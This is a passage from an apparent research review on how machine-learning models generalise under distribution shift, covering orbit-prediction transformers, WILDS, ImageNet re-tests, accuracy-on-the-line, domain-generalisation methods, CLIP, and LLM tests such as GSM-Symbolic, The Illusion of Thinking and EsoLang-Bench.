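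According to a second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially as the number of new elements in a query grows. Its proof assumes that each new element independently multiplies that chance by a factor below one. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the theory.

### A new question about familiar orbits

DataAlchemy changes the inputs, whereas an interpreter often has a new question about familiar material. An experiment with planets comes closer to that situation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded 1,000 positions in each. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On systems not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. At 100 steps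 ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved.

Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Newton explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

and his laws also answer questions that have nothing to do with predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything that could be used like Newton's laws.

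Under those laws, the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies at one moment determine what happens next. Together they make up the state. A learner that relied on the state should treat two orbits alike when their states are similar, even when it is learning something new about them. The inductive bias probe tests for this by teaching the network invented quantities:

1. Invent a quantity that is a simple function of the state.
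2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities.

Many predictions are compatible with 100 examples, so the probe does not mark them right or wrong. For each pair of inputs, it measures how close the predictions are on average,

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\right],$$

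where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. It then compares this with the figure for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. A network that relied on the state would match the oracle. The transformer did not. It gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested force directly. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same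 search on an oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

The oracle had an advantage because it was given the planet's mass. The transformer could barely have worked this out from positions, since a light planet's mass hardly affects its path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula was again wrong, with a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$. Three commercial LLMs also made mostly poor predictions in a smaller version of the force test.

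In a second experiment, networks trained on records of the board game Othello nearly always predicted a legal move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. This suggests that such networks learn about as much of the board as they need to predict plausible next moves, which was all their original training required. What they learned still helped with some new questions. A transformer first trained on game records scored 96% at judging which colour had more pieces, compared with 75% for one without that training.

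The test orbits resembled the training data because both came from the same kind of simulation. The transformer failed because the question was new, so a check for unusual inputs would not have predicted the failure.

### The reply from Liu and colleagues

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the transformer's design, beginning with how it received numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. The tokens' internal representations started out random, so neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues used a straight-line fit to read the coordinates back from the trained transformer's representations, which reached an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. They considered that too rough for calculating the distances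 that the law of gravity requires.

In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how this internal map depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

When the transformer received coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, small errors built up during long predictions until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training prevented this. With the best amount of noise, the transformer predicted orbits more accurately than any version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

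Even then, the transformer had something closer to Kepler's account than to Newton's. Its internal activity encoded the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the forces only at about 0.9. What reversed this was a shorter context. When Liu and colleagues let the transformer use two past positions instead of 100, the figure for forces rose to about 0.999 and the figure for ellipses fell to about 0.9. Newton's laws explain why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, they give approximately

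$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2 ,$$

where $\vec r_i$ is the planet's current position relative to the sun and $GM$ is the strength of the sun's pull. The next position follows from the last two, while two points are too few to trace out an ellipse.

The reply shows that a standard transformer can represent Newtonian forces and that the original negative result depended partly on design, but not that the problem is solved. Every planet in its experiment orbited the same sun, with $GM$ fixed at 1. If the suns had differed in mass, as they did in the original experiment, two positions would not have been enough to determine the strength of the pull, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the transformer but did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it remains unknown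 whether the two-position version would answer new questions better. The long-context version predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who judged by prediction alone would have chosen it. A context of two positions is an obvious choice only to someone who already knows the form of Newton's laws.

### Reversed roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the data and the architecture separately. Each of their problems gives one example of a pattern, ABA or ABB, and then two new tokens for the network to continue in the same way. The tokens were arbitrary, but if they were words, the answer after "lamp river river" and "stone apple" would be "apple", and after "lamp river lamp" and "stone apple" it would be "stone".

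In some training sets, half the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network could then do well by memorising which tokens were which. It could copy the first token of the query whenever the third was an A-token, and the second token otherwise. For the test, Li and Webb swapped the roles, so that former A-tokens appeared only in role B and former B-tokens only in role A. The memorised list then gave the wrong answer every time, but the pattern rule still worked. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test and networks with larger vocabularies passed it, though both did well on ordinary test problems. This is plausibly because a longer list of tokens takes longer to learn, while the rule stays the same size.

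Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the networks. They recorded the average internal activity for each pattern at the third token. Then they took a new problem, subtracted the average for its own pattern and added the average for the other. If the network relied on an abstract representation of the pattern, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern would give. They measured this when each network first reached 95% accuracy on ordinary problems. The answer switched in 0% of cases with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and nearly all cases with 500 or more. Training on more patterns also raised the switching rate. With 100 tokens, it was 5% for networks trained on two patterns and 95% for those trained on ten.

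The switching rate depended on training length and network size as well as variety. With small vocabularies, it eventually rose if training continued long after accuracy had levelled off. On the 50-token problems, a network with half a million parameters unexpectedly had a switching rate of 96% by the time it solved the task, compared with 0% for one with 86 million. Li and Webb think the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

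Architecture made little difference. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer, one at a time, and the switching rate stayed at about 90% or higher with a vocabulary of 10,000. It reached 100% in a much plainer network without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate tokens. Like the transformer, that network failed the swapped-role test with a small vocabulary and passed it with a large one, although it needed about twice as many training steps to learn the task. All of these networks were small and trained on simple patterns, and their internal mechanism matched only part of what earlier research had found in LLMs.

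### Data diversity, architecture and distance

Distance from the training data is a poor predictor of success. Li and Webb's swap was equally complete for small and large vocabularies, and whether a model passed depended on its training data. In DataAlchemy, one extra letter reduced accuracy to zero, while the transformer trained by reward generalised from four steps to eleven. Distance does matter in the extreme case where the training data contain no information about a new symbol, because no learner could succeed there.

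Changing the architecture altered the result for orbits but hardly affected the ABA and ABB patterns. These findings are compatible if a design change helps by ruling out a wrong solution that the data allow. With a context of only two positions, the model cannot fit a curve to a long history. In the pattern task, a large vocabulary had already made the model unlikely to learn the wrong solution, so changing the architecture could help little.

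Of the three, data diversity has the best support, but the amount of variety is a poor measure of how much it will help. Ten million solar systems are extremely varied, but an ellipse fits every orbit in them, so nothing in the training data penalised a network for lacking a law of force. More tokens helped Li and Webb's networks but hurt the orbit predictor, where they only divided a scale into finer bins and left fewer examples for each. Variety helps when it includes cases where the wrong rule gives the wrong answer. Developers can add such cases deliberately if they can foresee how future inputs or questions will differ. If nobody foresees the change, the training data will include such cases only by chance, which is more likely when the data are as broad as an LLM's.

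## Comparisons of test sets from new places, times and sources

Researchers have less control over real photographs or medical slides than over letter strings or simulated planets, which they generate with programs. But they usually know where each real example came from, so they can train a model on slides from some hospitals, test it on slides from another, and compare the result with a matched in-distribution test. The difference between the two scores is meant to measure how much the new source reduces performance, though it takes some care to rule out other causes.

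### Matched tests in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets for such comparisons, assembled with help from specialists in each field. In one of them, a model learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and then has to find them in North American ones. Comparing its score on the North American photographs with its score on other European ones can mislead, because wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to find. If the North American fields were more crowded, even a model trained on them would score lower, and it would be wrong to blame the lower score on the change of continent.

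A better comparison uses the same test photographs and changes the training data. Koh and colleagues trained one model on the original sources alone, and another on a mixture of about the same size that included some examples from the new sources. On the same wheat photographs, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%. This method needs many labelled examples from the new source, so for some datasets they used the simpler comparison.

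| Task | What is new in the test | Measure | In-distribution | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue slides | The hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify 182 animal species | The wildlife camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Identify 62 kinds of building or land use from satellite images | The years (2016 onwards, after training on images from before 2013) | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

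Macro F1 averages a score over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The satellite figures come from the mixed-training comparison and the other two from the simpler one. The simpler comparison is reasonable for the cameras, because there were 323 of them and the test cameras were chosen at random. It is less reliable for the hospitals, because there were only five and the one in the test set might have had unusually difficult slides.

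The satellite images also show that shifts in place and time can combine. Accuracy differed little between regions of the world unless the test images were also more recent than the training images, so a study that varied only the region would have missed this.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets that showed large drops, so these drops are not typical of distribution shifts in general. They left out several others. Models that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive lost little accuracy under many of the changes of product category and date that the team tried. In records of police stops in New York, models predicted much less accurately for some racial groups and places than for others, but training a model specifically on the worst-affected group or place did not help, so the shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suspected noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing. WILDS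 is good evidence that an ordinary change of hospital or camera can greatly reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate the average drop. Its scores also come from networks of 2020 and 2021 and are now out of date.

### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set with no distribution shift. Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, and many suspected that they had gradually fitted their models to those photographs. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions for checking them.

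Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 photographs, chance alone would produce a difference of about one point.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If repeated testing had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest to fit them to the old test. The new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that repeated testing had inflated all the scores by the same amount, but they thought a small difference in the photographs was more likely.

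Recht and colleagues had good evidence that small differences matter. Workers had looked at 48 photographs at a time and selected those that showed a given object. From the same pool, the researchers built three test sets of correctly labelled photographs, which differed in how often workers had selected them. Models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test when an average of 73% of workers had selected each photograph, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. The rule for choosing among correct photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the new pictures that were hardest for models were not noticeably harder for people.

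*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that these results can still be read as evidence that distribution shift explains the drop and that decades of reuse did not spoil the image tests. It adds that contamination is a much larger risk for LLMs trained on the whole internet. Image classifiers in 2019 were trained on a fixed set of images, so the test images could influence them only through their designers' choices.

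### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the ImageNet results turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on a new source against its in-distribution accuracy. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. The fit was best on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the top of the range, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The line has the form

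$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v ,$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies on the familiar and new sources, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion to the probit scale.

In an invented example, the slope $u$ is 0.9 and the intercept $v$ is −0.5. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.65, which converts back to about 74% accuracy on the new source. For a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy, the values are 1.64 and 0.98, which gives about 84%. The second model is therefore five points better than the first on the in-distribution test and nearly ten points better on the new source, but its accuracy is still eleven points lower on the new source than on the in-distribution test.

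Recht and colleagues had already shown how such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the pictures in a test follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s - \text{difficulty})$, average accuracy works out as

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test is then linear in skill, so the accuracies on two tests are linearly related. The invented slope and intercept would result if difficulty had a standard deviation of 1 in the old test, and a standard deviation of about 1.2 and a mean about 0.8 higher in the new one. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes the same pictures are hard for every model, which is false when models rely on different shortcuts.

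For the satellite images, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.984. It predicts scores much more precisely than the error bounds of Ben-David and colleagues, which give only a maximum error. Miller and colleagues also varied the size of the models, the length of training and the amount of data from the original source. These changes moved models along the line, so a developer who improves a model's score on the original source can often expect a better score on the new one. However, none of the changes made a model more robust than its score on the original source would predict.

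The tumour slides were an exception. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. This looks like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The new hospital's slides do not seem inherently difficult, since some networks classified them as accurately as they did the familiar ones. For the wildlife cameras, the $R^2$ was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those that were not.

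### Noisy labels and nuisance features

The relation can even reverse, so that the models that score best on familiar data score worst on data from the new source. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when a model memorises wrong labels in data with many nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the right answer.

Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a bridge "airport". Nothing about bridges explains the label, so a network can fit it only by using irrelevant details, perhaps the exact shade of a field. A network that memorises thousands of such labels ends up giving a little weight to many such details. On familiar data, the details vary in both directions and their effects largely cancel out. If a new source shifts many of them in an unlucky direction, their effects add up.

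For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and correctly gives one input a score of 2, the highest it ever gives. It also puts a weight of 0.03 on each of 100 nuisance features. On familiar data, these features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so together they typically change a score by only about 0.3. At a new source, the average of each feature shifts by one unit in the direction that lowers the score. The input's score falls by about 3, to around −1, and the model wrongly answers "no".

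Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this. For $k$ nuisance features with equal weights $w$, a highest score of $C$, and shifts that average one unit against the weights and vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of an error is at least

$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(w-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2w^2},$$

provided that $kw$ is at least $C$. With the numbers above and $\sigma = 1$, $\Gamma$ is about 5.6 and the chance of error is at least 99.6%. If the shifts had been as likely to help as to harm, they would mostly have cancelled out and the result would not apply.

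To test the idea on real images, Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region of the world was a clue to the label. In some runs they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had fitted all the corrupted labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to have lower accuracy on new ones. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit every corrupted label, for example because training ended early.

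Collecting more data of the same quality may not help. In an artificial version of the problem, larger noisy datasets always raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it after the shift, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more mistakes for the model to memorise. The data in the satellite experiment were deliberately heavily corrupted, so the result is evidence that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common.

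### Estimating accuracy without labels

Checking whether a shift follows a straight line normally requires correct answers for data from the new source, which are often expensive to obtain. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) partly avoided this need by measuring agreement, which is how often two networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. Across many pairs of networks, they found that where accuracy followed a line, agreement usually followed nearly the same one.

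Their method is to run several networks on familiar inputs and on unlabelled inputs from the new source, and measure how often each pair of networks agrees on each set. They fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale, then use it to predict a network's accuracy on the new source from its known accuracy on familiar inputs. For the re-collected ImageNet test, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, while the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. For a network with 80% accuracy on familiar inputs, the agreement line predicts 71% on the new photographs and the accuracy line gives 69%. The method's average error was two percentage points or less on the datasets where the linear relationships held.

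The linear trends were weak for both accuracy and agreement on the tumour slides and the wildlife cameras. A developer who sees scattered agreement therefore has reason not to trust the estimate. The two lines matched only for neural networks, and nobody had predicted the match from theory.

Agreement cannot reveal every failure, though. In the earlier example of the revised rule, the networks would agree as often as before, so the method would still predict 95% accuracy. Models that all gave "the green door" in the merchants' letters its ordinary meaning would also agree perfectly.

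### From one new source to another

Each of these lines compares a familiar source with one new source. A developer whose model copes with one new source would like to know whether it will cope with the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues studied this with language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025). The task was natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Somebody is making music" follows from "A woman is playing the cello", but "The concert is sold out" does not.

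Models from two families, OPT (2022) and OLMo2 (2024), were fine-tuned on 128 examples from one collection and tested on seven others. The table gives accuracy for the largest model in each family after training on the SNLI collection. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the familiar collection | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
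| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT seemed to generalise well on MNLI but to have learned nothing useful on PAWS, so testing it on only one of them would have been misleading. The model that did better on SciTail did worse on PAWS. PAWS contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", so a model that relies on shared words will do badly. PAWS was designed to test paraphrase, which is not quite the same task as SNLI, and this may explain part of the failure.

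Models that do better on the familiar test tend to do better on unfamiliar tests too, which can make results on different new sources look more consistent than they are. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Each time, they predicted its score on each unfamiliar test from its score on the familiar one, and recorded how far the real score was above or below the prediction. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one unfamiliar test also did so on another. The relation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others. Its direction for the same pair could also differ between models, and larger models were no more consistent.

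This is good evidence against judging generalisation by a single unfamiliar test, at least for inference, the only task tested. The models were much smaller than the leading LLMs of 2025. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the test sentences were in the models' original training text, although they found no sign of outright memorisation.

### Attempted remedies

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for coping with new sources, and many papers reported gains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under the same conditions in DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections, each divided into sources such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each collection, they held out one source at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one held out. Including repetitions, they trained 45,900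 networks.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the sources left out of training. The best specialised method, CORAL, which makes the average and spread of a network's internal features similar across sources, reached 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation, the method meant to find features with the same relation to the answer everywhere, reached 66.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended the comparison to fourteen methods in the published version, and none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

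Part of the explanation is how researchers choose each method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using familiar data, almost the same as ordinary training at 52.0%. When they used labelled data from the missing source instead, it scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. A developer facing a truly new source has no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, and they note that some earlier papers did not explain how the settings were chosen.

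Koh and colleagues got similar results on WILDS. On the wildlife cameras, invariant risk minimisation scored 15.1, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. The main exception was detecting abusive online comments, a task scored by the lowest accuracy for any demographic group. A method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised this score from 56% to 70%. The training data already included these groups, so the method could give more weight to their examples, which it can't do for a hospital that is missing from the data.

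The two studies differ on how best to choose a model. In DomainBed, familiar data were a better guide than a held-out training source. In WILDS, data from a new source not used in the final test were at least as good a guide as familiar data. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because WILDS has many more sources, while DomainBed has only a few that are very different from one another.

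Ordinary training has remained hard to beat. *ERM++* (2023) tuned it more thoroughly and reported better results on DomainBed than all recent specialised methods. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept the main part of the network fixed so that only the training method could affect the results. On three DomainBed collections, the averages for ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation were within half a point of each other. The paper also reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own new method, which may be real but need independent testing. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation and introduces a similar standard test for models that combine several kinds of input.

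Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned why a network trained only on photographs should recognise cartoons, and pointed out that anyone who needed this could collect and label some.

### Image models trained on the web

OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) to match images with their captions, using a very large collection of both from the web. CLIP recognised drawings, paintings and other unusual versions of common objects much more accurately than earlier classifiers did. Researchers disagree about whether it generalises to new kinds of image or whether its training data included similar ones.

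*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports the second view. It used a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, in datasets of tens of millions of images. It concludes that CLIP succeeds on renditions largely because its training data included them. It also cites earlier experiments in which models trained on the same data were about equally robust, regardless of their design or whether they had learned from captions. This fits the results from artificial tasks, in which the data usually mattered more than the architecture.

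*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports more mixed results. It trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images, keeping the model type, training process and class balance the same. One question was whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and on sketches of cats, would recognise a sketch of a dog. Training on more varied styles improved performance on unseen styles, so exposure to similar images is not the whole explanation. But the models still did worse than one that had been trained on images in those styles, and they failed on some styles. Surprisingly, adding examples of a style did not always help with new objects in that style.

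The standard tests may be too easy to show how well models generalise. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the sources within the usual collections are not well separated, and that CLIP scores highly on them without further training, possibly because of contamination. It proposes a harder test, in which CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet and then tested on a wider range of collections that differ in categories as well as style.

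Which explanation is right matters for images that are rare on the web, such as slides prepared with one hospital's unusual stain, though it matters little for sorting sketches of dogs. If CLIP mostly depends on having seen similar images, its high scores on drawings are poor evidence of how well it will classify those slides.

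## Tests of large language models on altered, rare and new problems

The doubt about CLIP applies to LLMs too, since their training text is seldom public. Testers can work around this by changing a familiar problem so that a memorised answer becomes wrong, by using material so rare that the training text probably contains little of it, or by writing new problems and keeping them secret. With each approach, a model can still fail or succeed for reasons that have little to do with generalisation.

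| Test | Other possible causes of failure | Other possible causes of success |
|---|---|---|
| Altered problem | The change makes the problem harder, longer or ambiguous | The altered version is also common in the training text |
| Rare material | The material is difficult even for someone who knows it | The training text contained enough examples after all |
| New problem | The test software withholds something the model needs | The developer trained the model on many similar problems, or someone built part of the solution into the software |

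### Counterfactual tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave LLMs pairs of tasks that use the same procedure under different assumptions, and called the unusual version of each pair counterfactual. One pair was ordinary addition and addition in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 makes 82 instead of 81. Another used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually did better than guessing on the counterfactual versions, but considerably worse than on the ordinary ones.

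A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added simple questions to check this. The altered version may also be harder for anyone. Most people could add in base nine on paper, but slowly. The most informative comparison is therefore between the unusual bases. The models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven. Base nine is no harder in principle than base eight, so the difference was probably due to how often each base appeared in the training text.

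Newer tests with altered premises use different tasks, so their scores don't measure how much of that gap remains. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find and change the central rule in standard problems. Fine-tuned models tended to apply the original rule even though the problem stated the new one. Their written reasoning contained the original rule, which is more direct evidence of reliance on memory than a wrong answer alone, but selected examples can't establish how common the failure is.

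*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about imagined changes, such as what would happen to shipping if ice sank (an example invented for this report). GPT-5.5 ranked first and Opus 4.7 second, both for giving a coherent chain of causes and for covering the relevant consequences, but all six models were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. When a scenario crossed several fields, some answers seemed to list relevant outcomes without connecting them properly. Answering these questions is closer to interpretation than adding in base nine is, since many answers could be acceptable. That also makes the scores harder to interpret, because strict marking and weak reasoning would both lower them.

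### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made much smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. A model that had memorised a problem about Sophie's 12 apples might fail on the same problem about Liam's 17. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs were not really reasoning.

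Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. A drop is hard to detect partly because the original set has just 100 questions. If a model has an 85% chance of answering each one correctly, luck alone typically moves its score by about 3.6 percentage points. The 5,000 variants are also less informative than they appear, because they are 50 versions each of 100 problems, and if one version is hard for a model, the others probably are too.

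Długosz and colleagues therefore gave each template its own difficulty in a statistical model of the chance $P$ of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1V + b_2\gamma + u_t$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, $u_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the size of the numbers in the question as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. For example, a question with 12 and 300 has a $\gamma$ of about 3.6. They first fitted the model without $\gamma$ to test whether variants were harder, then added $\gamma$ to test whether larger numbers were the reason.

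The numbers in the variants tended to be larger than in the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Allowing for this removed the significant drop in four of the eight models. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic. This suggests that it could set up the altered problems but not calculate the answers. For two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

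They argue that arithmetic slips should not count as failures of reasoning. The slips may still be failures to generalise, since models are probably trained less on large numbers than on small ones, but this would be a much narrower failure than the original paper claimed. The other twelve models showed no significant drop, but they may still have had a small one, which a test based on only 100 originals can easily miss.

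Mirzadeh and colleagues also added sentences that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Długosz and colleagues did not retest this, so their criticism does not affect that result. They retested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so neither study is evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Some of the same researchers later varied the size of familiar puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks,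 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

The models solved small versions, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. The reply pointed out that some answers were too long to fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per move, the limit allows about 6,400 moves, which is enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, models could write one. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The reply found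 that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test had counted every answer to these versions as a failure.

Including the unsolvable items was plainly an error, but the length limit does not explain all the failures. The models were already failing at about ten disks, where the list of moves needs only some 10,000 tokens. A better explanation may be that a single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all 1,023 moves correctly in only 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it will almost never succeed. A model can therefore have learned the method and still fail to carry it out reliably.

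Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) retested both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the unsolvable cases were removed. Solution length is a poor measure of difficulty in the river-crossing puzzle, because a boat for four can take any number of pairs across by repeatedly carrying two pairs over and one pair back.

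The length limit cannot explain another result from Shojaee and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but not a river crossing with three pairs that takes 11. They suggested that examples of the crossing were scarce on the web.

### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested the effect of scarce training data with five obscure programming languages invented mostly for amusement. Brainfuck has only eight commands, such as "move one cell to the right" and "add one". Befunge programs run in different directions across a grid, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Almost nobody uses these languages at work, so developers have little reason to train models on them.

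The test has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program had to pass all six of its test cases to count as correct. The best models solved every problem in Python. The table shows the highest score among five models in each obscure language, and the number of projects labelled with that language on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Language | Labelled projects | Best score |
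|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

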